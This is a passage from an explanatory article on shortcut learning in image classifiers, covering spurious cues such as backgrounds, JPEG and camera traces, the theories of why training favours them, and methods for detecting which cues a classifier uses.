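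An AUC of 0.58 is only a little better than guessing, but colour was one cue among many. When the researchers covered each person with a rectangle, a network given the rest of the COCO picture reached 0.71. When only the rectangle's size and position were visible, the AUC was still 0.58, partly because people labelled female filled more of the picture (an average of 18%, against 13%). Unlike Model and Shamir's patches, these cues partly carried over between datasets. A network trained on COCO pictures with the people covered scored 0.61 on OpenImages, so testing a classifier on a second dataset may not reveal that it relies on such cues.

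The cues are difficult to remove because they are so widespread. Meister and colleagues tried training a network to erase whatever reveals the gender label. About 77% of the pixels it erased were background, including parts that an object classifier may need. Meister and colleagues stress that their work shows only that the cues exist, not that other classifiers use them or that the cues do harm.

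### Traces of the camera and the file

Photographs also carry traces of how someone took, saved and resized them. Most are stored as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail whose absence people rarely notice. A quality setting controls how much detail is lost, and another controls whether colour is stored more coarsely than brightness. Differences between the usual settings are hard to see, but a network can detect them, as the networks in Saleknia and Sabokrou's study detected resizing.

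Traces left by image processing can matter in practice. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple system that finds faulty products by comparing each picture with pictures of sound ones. It missed 4% of the faulty products at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures. The old method left fine, jagged detail that raised every picture's fault score, and the better method smoothed this detail away.

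Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of how images were taken and processed in the output of 47 vision encoders. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to identify, for example, which of six JPEG settings an image had. Encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, generally kept the most information about these traces. With the best of them, the classifier identified the JPEG setting over 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Encoders trained on images without labels or captions generally kept the least.

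The camera also leaves traces in a picture. The researchers blacked out 95% of each picture to stop the classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. The classifier still named the camera's manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time with all the CLIP-like encoders, and more than 30% of the time with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

An encoder can retain a trace without letting it affect what it recognises. Ramos and colleagues therefore devised a test that Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) later turned into a measure called distraction. A simple classifier gives each test picture the label of the example pictures whose representations are most similar to its own. The researchers run it under two arrangements. Suppose the test picture is a hydrant saved at low quality. In the helpful arrangement, the example pictures of hydrants are also low quality and all the other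 examples are high quality. In the misleading arrangement, the hydrants are high quality and everything else is low quality, so a parking meter may seem more similar to the test picture than another hydrant does. Distraction is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{distraction} = \left|A_{\text{helpful}} - A_{\text{misleading}}\right|$$

If the classifier labels 80% of test pictures correctly in the helpful arrangement and 70% in the misleading one, the distraction is 10 percentage points. An encoder that ignored JPEG quality would have a distraction of zero.

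Ramos and colleagues found that JPEG settings had the largest effect of the four kinds of processing they tried, and that CLIP-like encoders were the most affected. They also tested camera type, using 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene, photographed once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other scenes. One encoder did this almost perfectly when the other pictures came from the partner's type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

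These arrangements are extreme. When the researchers assigned the processing settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same setting. The traces greatly reduce accuracy mainly when they correlate with what the picture shows.

### How the traces become shortcuts

Stojnić and colleagues argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that training data create this problem because different subjects tend to be photographed and saved differently. They examined 40 million captioned web images that still had camera details attached. Pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because photographers zoom in on the players. Exposure times differed between photos of birds and photos of kitchens, and apertures differed between photos of weddings and photos of eyewear.

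In ImageNet, JPEG settings were only weakly associated with the classes. Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.047 for the common version and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both figures are probably inflated, because by a rough calculation, random variation alone would produce a value of about 0.03 with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million images. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but they had also seen more images and been trained somewhat differently.

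A controlled test is more convincing. The researchers defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then re-saved every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. At $p = 0\%$, the setting is unrelated to the class. At $p = 100\%$, knowing the setting narrows the 1,000 classes down to the roughly 45 that share it.

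They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of several values of $p$. As $p$ rose, the networks' representations contained more information about the JPEG setting, and distraction increased. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures barely changed when the association was weak but fell markedly when it was strong. On test pictures saved with the same class settings as the training pictures, accuracy rose with $p$, so a developer who tested only on pictures like these would rate the network that did worst on ordinary pictures as the best.

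The networks also became better at revealing traces that played no part in the experiment, such as resizing and the make of the camera. They had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. A comparison of their layers supports this. Networks detect JPEG traces in their early layers whether or not the traces are useful. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet loses much of this information in its later layers, but one trained with a strong association keeps it.

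The strong associations in this test are far above those in ordinary ImageNet. Cramér's V roughly equals $p$, so ordinary ImageNet corresponds to a $p$ of about 5% at most, a level at which the test found no noticeable loss of accuracy. The association may be stronger in captioned web images. In a random sample of them, it was 0.255 for combinations of camera details and topics, but this figure isn't directly comparable because it concerns different traces and categories. The researchers trained CLIP-like models on that sample and on two others of the same size, selected to have associations of 0.166 and 0.396. The models trained on the sample with the strongest association were the most easily distracted by camera type and the worst at recognising objects.

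### Reducing sensitivity to the traces

If networks rely on fine pixel detail, disturbing that detail during training should make it less useful. Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet while randomly blurring pictures, changing their colours or turning them grey. Blur alone made the network less sensitive to JPEG compression and resizing, but hardly affected its sensitivity to the camera. Using all three alterations reduced both kinds of sensitivity. DINOv2, one of the encoders that Ramos and colleagues found least sensitive, was trained with the same three alterations.

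The other remedy adds one layer to an already trained encoder to adjust its representations. The researchers train a small classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the adjusted representations, then train the layer to make that classifier fail while changing the representations as little as possible. They then retrain the classifier on the new representations and repeat the process ten times.

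The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The first row already includes the random alterations that developers commonly use.

| Remedy | JPEG setting named | Camera make named | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Blur, colour changes and grey | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
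| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 11.1% | | | | |

The researchers trained the added layer using only JPEG settings, but it also reduced the influence of traces left by resizing and by the camera. This is encouraging because developers can't list every trace in advance. The result also differs from earlier work on visible cues, where making a model rely less on one cue made it rely more on others.

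Stojnić and colleagues say that the remedies do not reduce performance. This is true of the widely used encoders to which they added the layer, whose accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. But ResNet-50 lost 1.7 points with both remedies, and its distraction was under 5 points without them, even in arrangements designed to mislead it. For a network like this, the remedies may not be worth the loss unless the traces are likely to coincide with the labels, as they could if a water company photographed all its hydrants with one model of phone and took the other pictures from the web.

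Training on blurred, recoloured and grey pictures also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. This is weak evidence that the camera traces had been lowering its accuracy, since training on grey pictures could help with sketches anyway. The added layer is a better test because it involves no such training. It improved many encoders' results on sketches and other unusual images, especially for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes worsened the results of less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

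Sensitivity to fine detail helps with some tasks. The networks trained with $p$ at 50% or 100% were better than an ordinary network at telling AI-generated images from photographs, which may help explain why CLIP is good at this.

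## Why does training favour these cues?

Classifiers learn to use pavements, copyright tags and compression settings because these cues lower their average error on the training images. Sometimes the cue predicts the label better than what the classifier has learned about the object. But networks also neglect features of the object that predict the label perfectly, so the cue's accuracy can't be the only reason.

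### When the background is the better predictor

Suppose a classifier has to tell fire hydrants from old cast-iron garden pumps, which look similar, and the two labels are equally common. The shape it detects matches the label in 90% of the training pictures. Hydrants mostly stand on pavements and pumps on lawns, so the background matches the label in 95%. Within each class, a misleading shape is equally likely on either background.

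The odds that the shape is right are 9 to 1, and the odds that the background is right are 19 to 1. Odds from independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. The shape raises or lowers the log-odds of "hydrant" by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and the background by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$.

| What a picture of a hydrant shows | Share of hydrant pictures | Log-odds for "hydrant" | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
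| Hydrant-like shape, pavement | 85.5% | +5.14 | Hydrant |
| Pump-like shape, pavement | 9.5% | +0.75 | Hydrant |
| Hydrant-like shape, lawn | 4.5% | −0.75 | Pump |
| Pump-like shape, lawn | 0.5% | −5.14 | Pump |

When the background and the shape disagree, the best rule follows the background, so the shape affects the classifier's confidence but never its answer. This rule is right 95% of the time in training and on any test set from the same source, but only 50% of the time if the backgrounds become random. A classifier that used only the shape would be right 90% of the time in both cases.

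Any method that minimises the average error in this example will follow the background, whether or not it uses a neural network. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for a simple kind of model, a trade-off between low reliance on a spurious cue and low error on data like the training data.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, report a real case much like the invented one. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of one batch of training pictures and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. A network with standard training scored 91.1% on the training pictures and 23.7% on the test pictures.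 The same kind of network trained on grey pictures scored 73.0% on the test. (If the two batches are equally large, no rule based on colour and shape could beat 85% in training, so the first network had presumably memorised some pictures as well.)

### How a perfect feature can be neglected

In a clear photograph, a real hydrant's shape predicts the label more than 90% of the time. To see why a network might still neglect shape, suppose that shape always matches the label but the network learns to use the background first.

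Training changes a network in small steps, and pictures that the network already gets right with confidence contribute little to each step. With the logistic loss, a common choice for the penalty $\ell$, a picture's pull on a feature that always agrees with the label equals the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Before training this is 0.5 for every picture. Once the network has fitted the background at log-odds of 2.94, it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05 for the 95% of pictures with the usual background, and 0.95 for the other 5%. The average pull on the shape is then

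$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

The training signal falls by about four fifths before the network has learned anything about shape, and half of the remaining signal comes from the few pictures with unusual backgrounds.

But 0.095 is still above zero. In a model with only two adjustable numbers, one for each cue, the shape's weight would keep growing with further training while the background's levelled off, so the shape would eventually outweigh the background. That model is given the shape as a ready-made number, but a real network has to learn to detect it from pixels. A weak pull may make this so slow that training ends first.

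*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a version of this effect, in which features that appear in many pictures of a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. (The gradient is the set of pulls on all the network's numbers.) Pezeshki and colleagues give a general definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

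$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that making the first stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a flat sheet. The classes differed both horizontally and vertically. When they overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, the network used both differences and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network learned that line and used only the horizontal difference. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not change this result.

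Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it has no errors left to learn chess from. They see the problem as the failure to learn chess too, not the learning of the arrows. They add that gradient starvation can be useful when the strongest feature still holds in new data, because ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

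Coloured MNIST is poor evidence for gradient starvation in particular, because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does, so any good learner would use it. A clearer test needs an object feature that predicts the label at least as well as the cue does.

### Simple cues and complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard networks on pictures that each stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car. In the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. A network could get about 95% right from the photograph alone. All four networks scored 100% on the stacked pictures. When the researchers shuffled the photographs among the test pictures, the scores barely changed, but when they shuffled the digits, the predictions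 became random.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Many researchers think it is one reason networks work well on new data, but they have usually not defined "simple". Shah and colleagues define it for artificial data by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. If low values of a feature mean one label and high values the other, one threshold separates the classes. If the labels alternate in seven bands along the scale, separating the classes takes six thresholds.

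In their most surprising experiment, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of the seven-band features predicted it 100% of the time. Small networks trained on all the features relied only on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Unlike with the hydrants and pumps, this reliance can't be rational, because using the neglected features would have raised accuracy even on ordinary test data.

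Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious cues in photographs tend to be simple, but they present this as a hypothesis. Nobody can count the thresholds needed to recognise a pavement. There is a risk of circularity too. The Gradient's essay on shortcuts says that networks always learn the easiest possible solution, which explains little unless one can say beforehand which solution is easiest. (The essay also describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour. They were smelling the paint.)

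### How easily a network can extract a cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately vary a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They criticise the definition of gradient starvation because its term "strength" mixes the two.

Training can favour a cue because its numerical values are large, even when another feature is more reliable. One study trained small networks on artificial data containing a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut whose values were scaled up. Some use of the shortcut is justified whenever it carries extra information, so the study compared each network with the best possible classifier. The networks relied on the shortcut more than was justified, and when its values were large enough,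 they relied on it more than on the core feature. This over-reliance was greater in deeper networks and almost absent in networks without non-linear steps between their layers.

In pictures, a cue's availability may depend largely on how much of the image it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image, with colours that indicated the label, and trained ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50. The model relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable of the two. A pavement usually covers more of a photograph than the hydrant does, which could help explain why changing the background so impaired recognition of the small pasted objects in Fatima and colleagues' test.

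The researchers then used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and gradually made the background more predictive. On test pictures where the two disagreed, accuracy fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have. It recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes don't affect how well the background predicts the label, so they are good evidence that availability matters separately from predictiveness.

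Hermann and colleagues also derive a formula for very wide networks with two layers. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the availability of two features, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ measure how far apart the features set the two classes. The network relies more on the first feature when

$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

If the shape is right 95% of the time ($\mu = 1.64$) and the background 90% ($\mu = 1.28$), the network will rely more on the background than on the shape once the background is about 1.3 times as available. The derivation involves several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity analysed, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

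### Memorising the exceptions

Pictures with unusual backgrounds should correct a network that relies on the background. In the example of the perfect shape feature, they supplied half of the remaining training signal. But a large network can also classify these pictures correctly by memorising them individually, and they then stop contributing to the training signal.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women. They grouped the pictures by combination of hair colour and gender and recorded the highest error rate of any group, which was usually that of blond men. During training they gave rare groups extra weight so that every group counted equally.

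Larger networks had lower average error but did worse on the worst group. The smallest network made errors on 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors at all, yet misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing. They had fitted every blond man in the training set without learning to recognise new ones. (Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so a small network is no cure by itself.)

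Sagawa and colleagues think that training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest pictures to memorise. If the background predicts the label in 95% of 1,000 pictures of hydrants and pumps, and the shape does so in 90%, a network that follows the background has to memorise about 50 exceptions, while one that follows the shape has to memorise about 100. Simulations support this. Larger models did worse on the group they classified least accurately only when exceptions were rare and the spurious cue was at least as clear as the core feature. When half the examples were exceptions, the larger models did better.

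The memorisation account doesn't explain every case. A network that minimised memorisation should use a perfect shape feature, because it would then have nothing to memorise. Something like starvation or low availability is needed to explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' tests did not.

### What the proofs cover

Mathematicians can prove how training behaves only in models much simpler than those that classify photographs. The table sets the proofs beside the observations.

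| Explanation | Proved for | Observed in deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| A strong feature starves a weaker one | Very wide networks, treated as linear in their weights, with two labels and two slightly linked features | Results on digits and faces fit it but don't isolate it |
| The simplest feature crowds out the others | Networks with one hidden layer, on artificial data | Digits stacked on photographs |
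| Availability outweighs predictivity | Very wide two-layer networks, with approximations | Circles and squares; Waterbirds |
| Large models memorise the exceptions | Linear models with added random inputs that allow memorising | CelebA |

Proofs that training favours these cues often assume extreme conditions. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a large enough model will misclassify at least two thirds of the group it does worst on, but their proof requires at least 99.95% of the training examples to follow the spurious pattern. Shah and colleagues prove that when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label perfectly, a network puts nearly all its weight on the simple one. Their proof covers only a fixed number of training steps, so the network might still learn the complex feature later.

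The proofs also don't form a single theory, because each defines a feature differently. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, propose a more general definition and show simplicity bias under it, again for networks with a single hidden layer. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that researchers still had no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. For deep networks trained on photographs, all four explanations therefore remain plausible interpretations of experiments, and more than one may apply to the same network.

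### Texture and shape

The best-known experiments on which features networks favour compare two cues in the object itself, its shape and its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and convolutional networks (CNNs) sorted the pictures into 16 classes. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

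An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so its texture isn't a spurious cue in the way a pavement is. But texture is a less dependable guide than shape, and it seems to be highly available. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's outline, had the right ImageNet class among its first five guesses 70% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made the textures useless, the same network scored only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time. So the network's design doesn't prevent it from using shape, and the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

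Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. In the mixed pictures, the texture fills the background as well as the object, and it often includes bits of outline. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A network might also choose texture over shape when the two conflict because the picture contains more texture, even if it doesn't need texture to classify ordinary photographs.

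They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into 9 pieces and shuffled them to disrupt overall shape, and used 36 pieces to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture while keeping most edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Viewer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
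|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape. But by their own measurements, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from how much each change removes. They acknowledge that neither method removes its target completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

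Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further problems with the mixed pictures. People often disagreed about which texture a picture showed. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class instead of the 16, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so the usual score ignores most of their answers. On a new set of clearer pictures, the researchers measured ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. But the new pictures show shape and texture separately, in classes the researchers chose because people recognise them by one or the other. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both about equally well, but not which one it follows when they conflict.

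These results don't show that older networks see shape as people do. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. Both pictures contain the same local detail, so a network can name both animals only by using the arrangement of the pieces. Two transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but one trained only on labels got both pictures right in 24% of pairs, while one trained with captions did so in 78%. Training on repainted pictures greatly raised networks' scores on the older shape test but barely raised their scores on this one, so a network can apparently get a high score on the older test by getting worse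 at texture.

"Texture bias" is probably too narrow a name for the 2018 finding. The safer conclusion is that networks with basic ImageNet training rely heavily on small local details, whether surface patterns or pieces of outline, and make less use than people do of how the parts fit together. Availability could explain this, since a network can detect a local detail in its first few layers, but none of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

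### Where in the network it happens

A network that neglects a core feature may fail to detect it, or may detect it but not use it. Shah and colleagues looked only at their networks' outputs, which don't show which of these happened. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked at the layers between input and output.

One experiment divided each network into six blocks of layers, trained some blocks on biased pictures and the rest on clean ones, in which the cue was unrelated to the label, and then tested the combined network on clean pictures. It covered four network designs and three biases: a small digit in the corner of each picture, the backgrounds of Waterbirds, and the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. Most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. After training on the strongly biased version of Waterbirds, ResNet-18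 misclassified 18.2% of the clean test pictures, compared with 2.1% after clean training.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's summary, early layers mostly encode the spurious cue and later ones mostly forget the core feature. No single block was responsible for the whole effect. The finding about later layers held for every design and every bias. When only the last layer was trained on clean pictures and the rest on biased ones, 67 to 88% of the extra errors disappeared. "Forget" may therefore be the wrong word, because most of the information about the object had reached the last layer, which had learned not to use it. This is the reasoning behind retraining only the last layer as a remedy.

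The dataset and the network's design together accounted for more than 80% of the variation in where networks encoded the cue. In DeiT, a transformer, about 80% of the encoding of the corner digit took place in the second and third blocks, while in the convolutional networks it peaked in the fourth. In CelebA, the fifth block of six contributed most in all four designs, presumably because gender is harder to work out from pixels than a digit in a corner. A remedy aimed at particular layers would therefore have to target different layers depending on the dataset and design.

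These results count against the strongest version of starvation, in which the network never learns the core feature, at least for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Such networks can already detect many shapes before they are trained on biased pictures. Starvation may matter more for networks trained only on biased pictures, because they start without this ability.

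## How can one find out which cues a classifier uses?

Training tends to favour large, easily detected cues, but a developer cannot infer from this which ones a particular hydrant classifier has learned. Several kinds of test can help, and they differ mainly in what the developer needs beforehand, such as a well-labelled dataset, a suspicion about a particular cue, or a day or two to look through pictures.

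### Counting what appears with what

The easiest check is to examine the dataset itself, without a classifier. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that searches a dataset's images and labels for unusual patterns. In COCO, for example, people appear in 43% of the pictures that contain food, but in 15% of those with broccoli and 56% of those with hot dogs. A classifier trained on COCO could therefore treat a person in the picture as weak evidence against broccoli.

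REVISE also sorts all the objects in a dataset by how much of the picture they fill, and divides them into five groups with the same number of objects. If aeroplanes varied in size the way other objects do, about 20% would be in the group of the largest objects. In COCO, 77% are, because few photographs show an aeroplane far away in the sky.

To measure the variety of settings, a separate network assigns each picture to one of 16 kinds of scene, and REVISE computes the entropy for each object:

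$$H = -\sum_{s=1}^{16} p_s \log_2 p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of the object's pictures that show scene $s$. An object that appears in only one kind of scene scores 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 kinds scores 4. Baseball gloves score low because nearly all of them are on baseball fields. The program then suggests what to search for next. COCO's furniture, for example, is mostly in homes and hotels. Pictures of furniture in snow would add the most variety but are hard to find, so sports fields and parks are a better choice.

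Counting works only for things that a person or a model has labelled. COCO labels 80 kinds of object, including fire hydrants but not pavements, and the scene network makes mistakes. *GELDA* (2023) reduces the need for existing labels by having a language model propose attributes and a vision-language model label them. This probably helps with pavements, but a language model is unlikely to propose the bubbles in Dietterich's insect vials. Counting also cannot show whether a classifier uses a pattern. Wang and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which patterns matter.

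### Changing one thing in the picture

An intervention changes one thing in a picture and keeps the rest the same, so any change in the classifier's answer must come from the edit. This gives stronger evidence than comparing different photographs, as in the study of hydrants and storm drains.

Researchers have removed objects (the keyboards in Shetty and colleagues' study), added marks (the copyright tag on the sports car) and replaced backgrounds (ImageNet-9). In each case someone had to choose the change and have a way to make it. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates most of this by editing captions. One model writes a caption for a test photograph. A language model then changes one element of the caption, such as the background, another object or an adjective, and a filter discards changes that would affect the label. Finally, the method finds inputs with which an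 image generator reproduces the original photograph, then runs the generator again with the changed caption, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Prabhu and colleagues used the 15 ImageNet classes that Moayeri and colleagues had singled out for their strong context cues. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

| Model | Original photographs | Regenerated with the same caption | One random word changed | One chosen element changed |
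|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B, a transformer | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The third column is a control. Regenerating a photograph without changing its caption hardly affected accuracy, so redrawing a picture does not by itself cause many errors. But this control adds nothing new to the picture, so a badly drawn new background could still cause errors.

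Some edits also spoil the label. The label "space bar" is no longer correct once an edit has turned the typewriter in the picture into a stapler. Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If 5% of all the edited pictures have spoiled labels and the classifiers got all of those wrong, this would account for about 4 points of the drop for each model that starts near 80% accuracy. That is most of ResNet-50's loss of 5.8 points. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 pictures, but it means that the average drops are a poor measure of how much the models rely on context.

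An edit can also change features that the caption doesn't describe. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Edits to the background affected the models' confidence most, but the raters judged these edits the least successful, partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region.

LANCE is more useful for suggesting cues. Replacing the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers made ResNet-50 miss the sled, probably because few schnauzers pull sleds in ImageNet. Nobody had to suspect beforehand that the dogs' breed mattered. However, the method can only find cues that a caption can describe, so it would miss JPEG settings.

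### Maps of the influential regions

A saliency map requires only the classifier and one photograph. One of the simplest kinds, the class activation map, follows directly from the way many convolutional networks compute their scores.

Near its end, ResNet-50 divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 positions and records how strongly each of 2,048 features is present at each position. Let $A_j(p)$ be the strength of feature $j$ at position $p$. The network averages each feature over the 49 positions, multiplies the average by a weight $w_{kj}$ for class $k$, and adds up the results with a constant $b_k$:

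$$f_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_p A_j(p)\right) + b_k$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the features at each position first:

$$f_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_p M_k(p) + b_k, \qquad M_k(p) = \sum_j w_{kj}A_j(p)$$

The numbers $M_k(p)$ form the class activation map, and each measures how much one position contributes to the score for class $k$. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph and colouring it gives a picture with bright patches.

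Suppose that only two features count towards "hydrant", a metal cap with weight 2 and a kerb with weight 1.5. A position where the cap has strength 3 contributes 6, and so does a position where the kerb has strength 4. The map would be equally bright at both positions, so a developer might worry that the classifier uses kerbs to recognise hydrants.

The sum is exact, but it does not show what would happen without the kerb. Each position near the end of the network depends on a large part of the picture, so a bright patch on the hydrant may be partly due to the pavement around it. A cue that covers the whole picture, such as a slight blur, has no particular place on the map.

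### Do the maps reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with classifiers they had deliberately made faulty. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the added cue if adding it to other pictures changed the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. Classifiers without the fault changed their answer less than 10% of the time.

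This study tested four kinds of gradient-based saliency maps, which estimate how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. It did not test class activation maps. The researchers rated each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated pictures get close to 0.

| Kind of map | Hands, classifier uses the tag | Hands, classifier ignores the tag | Dogs, classifier uses the tag | Dogs, classifier ignores the tag |
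|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag whether the classifier uses it or ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the ideal slightly better when the classifier ignored the tag. A bright tag on the map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. With the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably.

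A developer who does not know about the tag may also look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound classifiers on such pictures. For hands, three of the four kinds of map had similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the fault seemed to change the maps. That would hardly help the developer, who has no sound classifier for comparison and cannot see a tag highlighted in a picture that has none.

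The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants beforehand that the classifier might use spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included TCAV, which tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the prediction of a class, and a method that lists the most influential training pictures. The table gives the median ratings of the faulty classifier.

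| Explanation shown | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

People who had no warning and saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound classifier a 4 and the faulty one a 3, so the maps made them more doubtful of the faulty one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning, since those people did not reject the faulty classifier. That conclusion is a little too harsh, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer in a hurry might well release a classifier with that rating.

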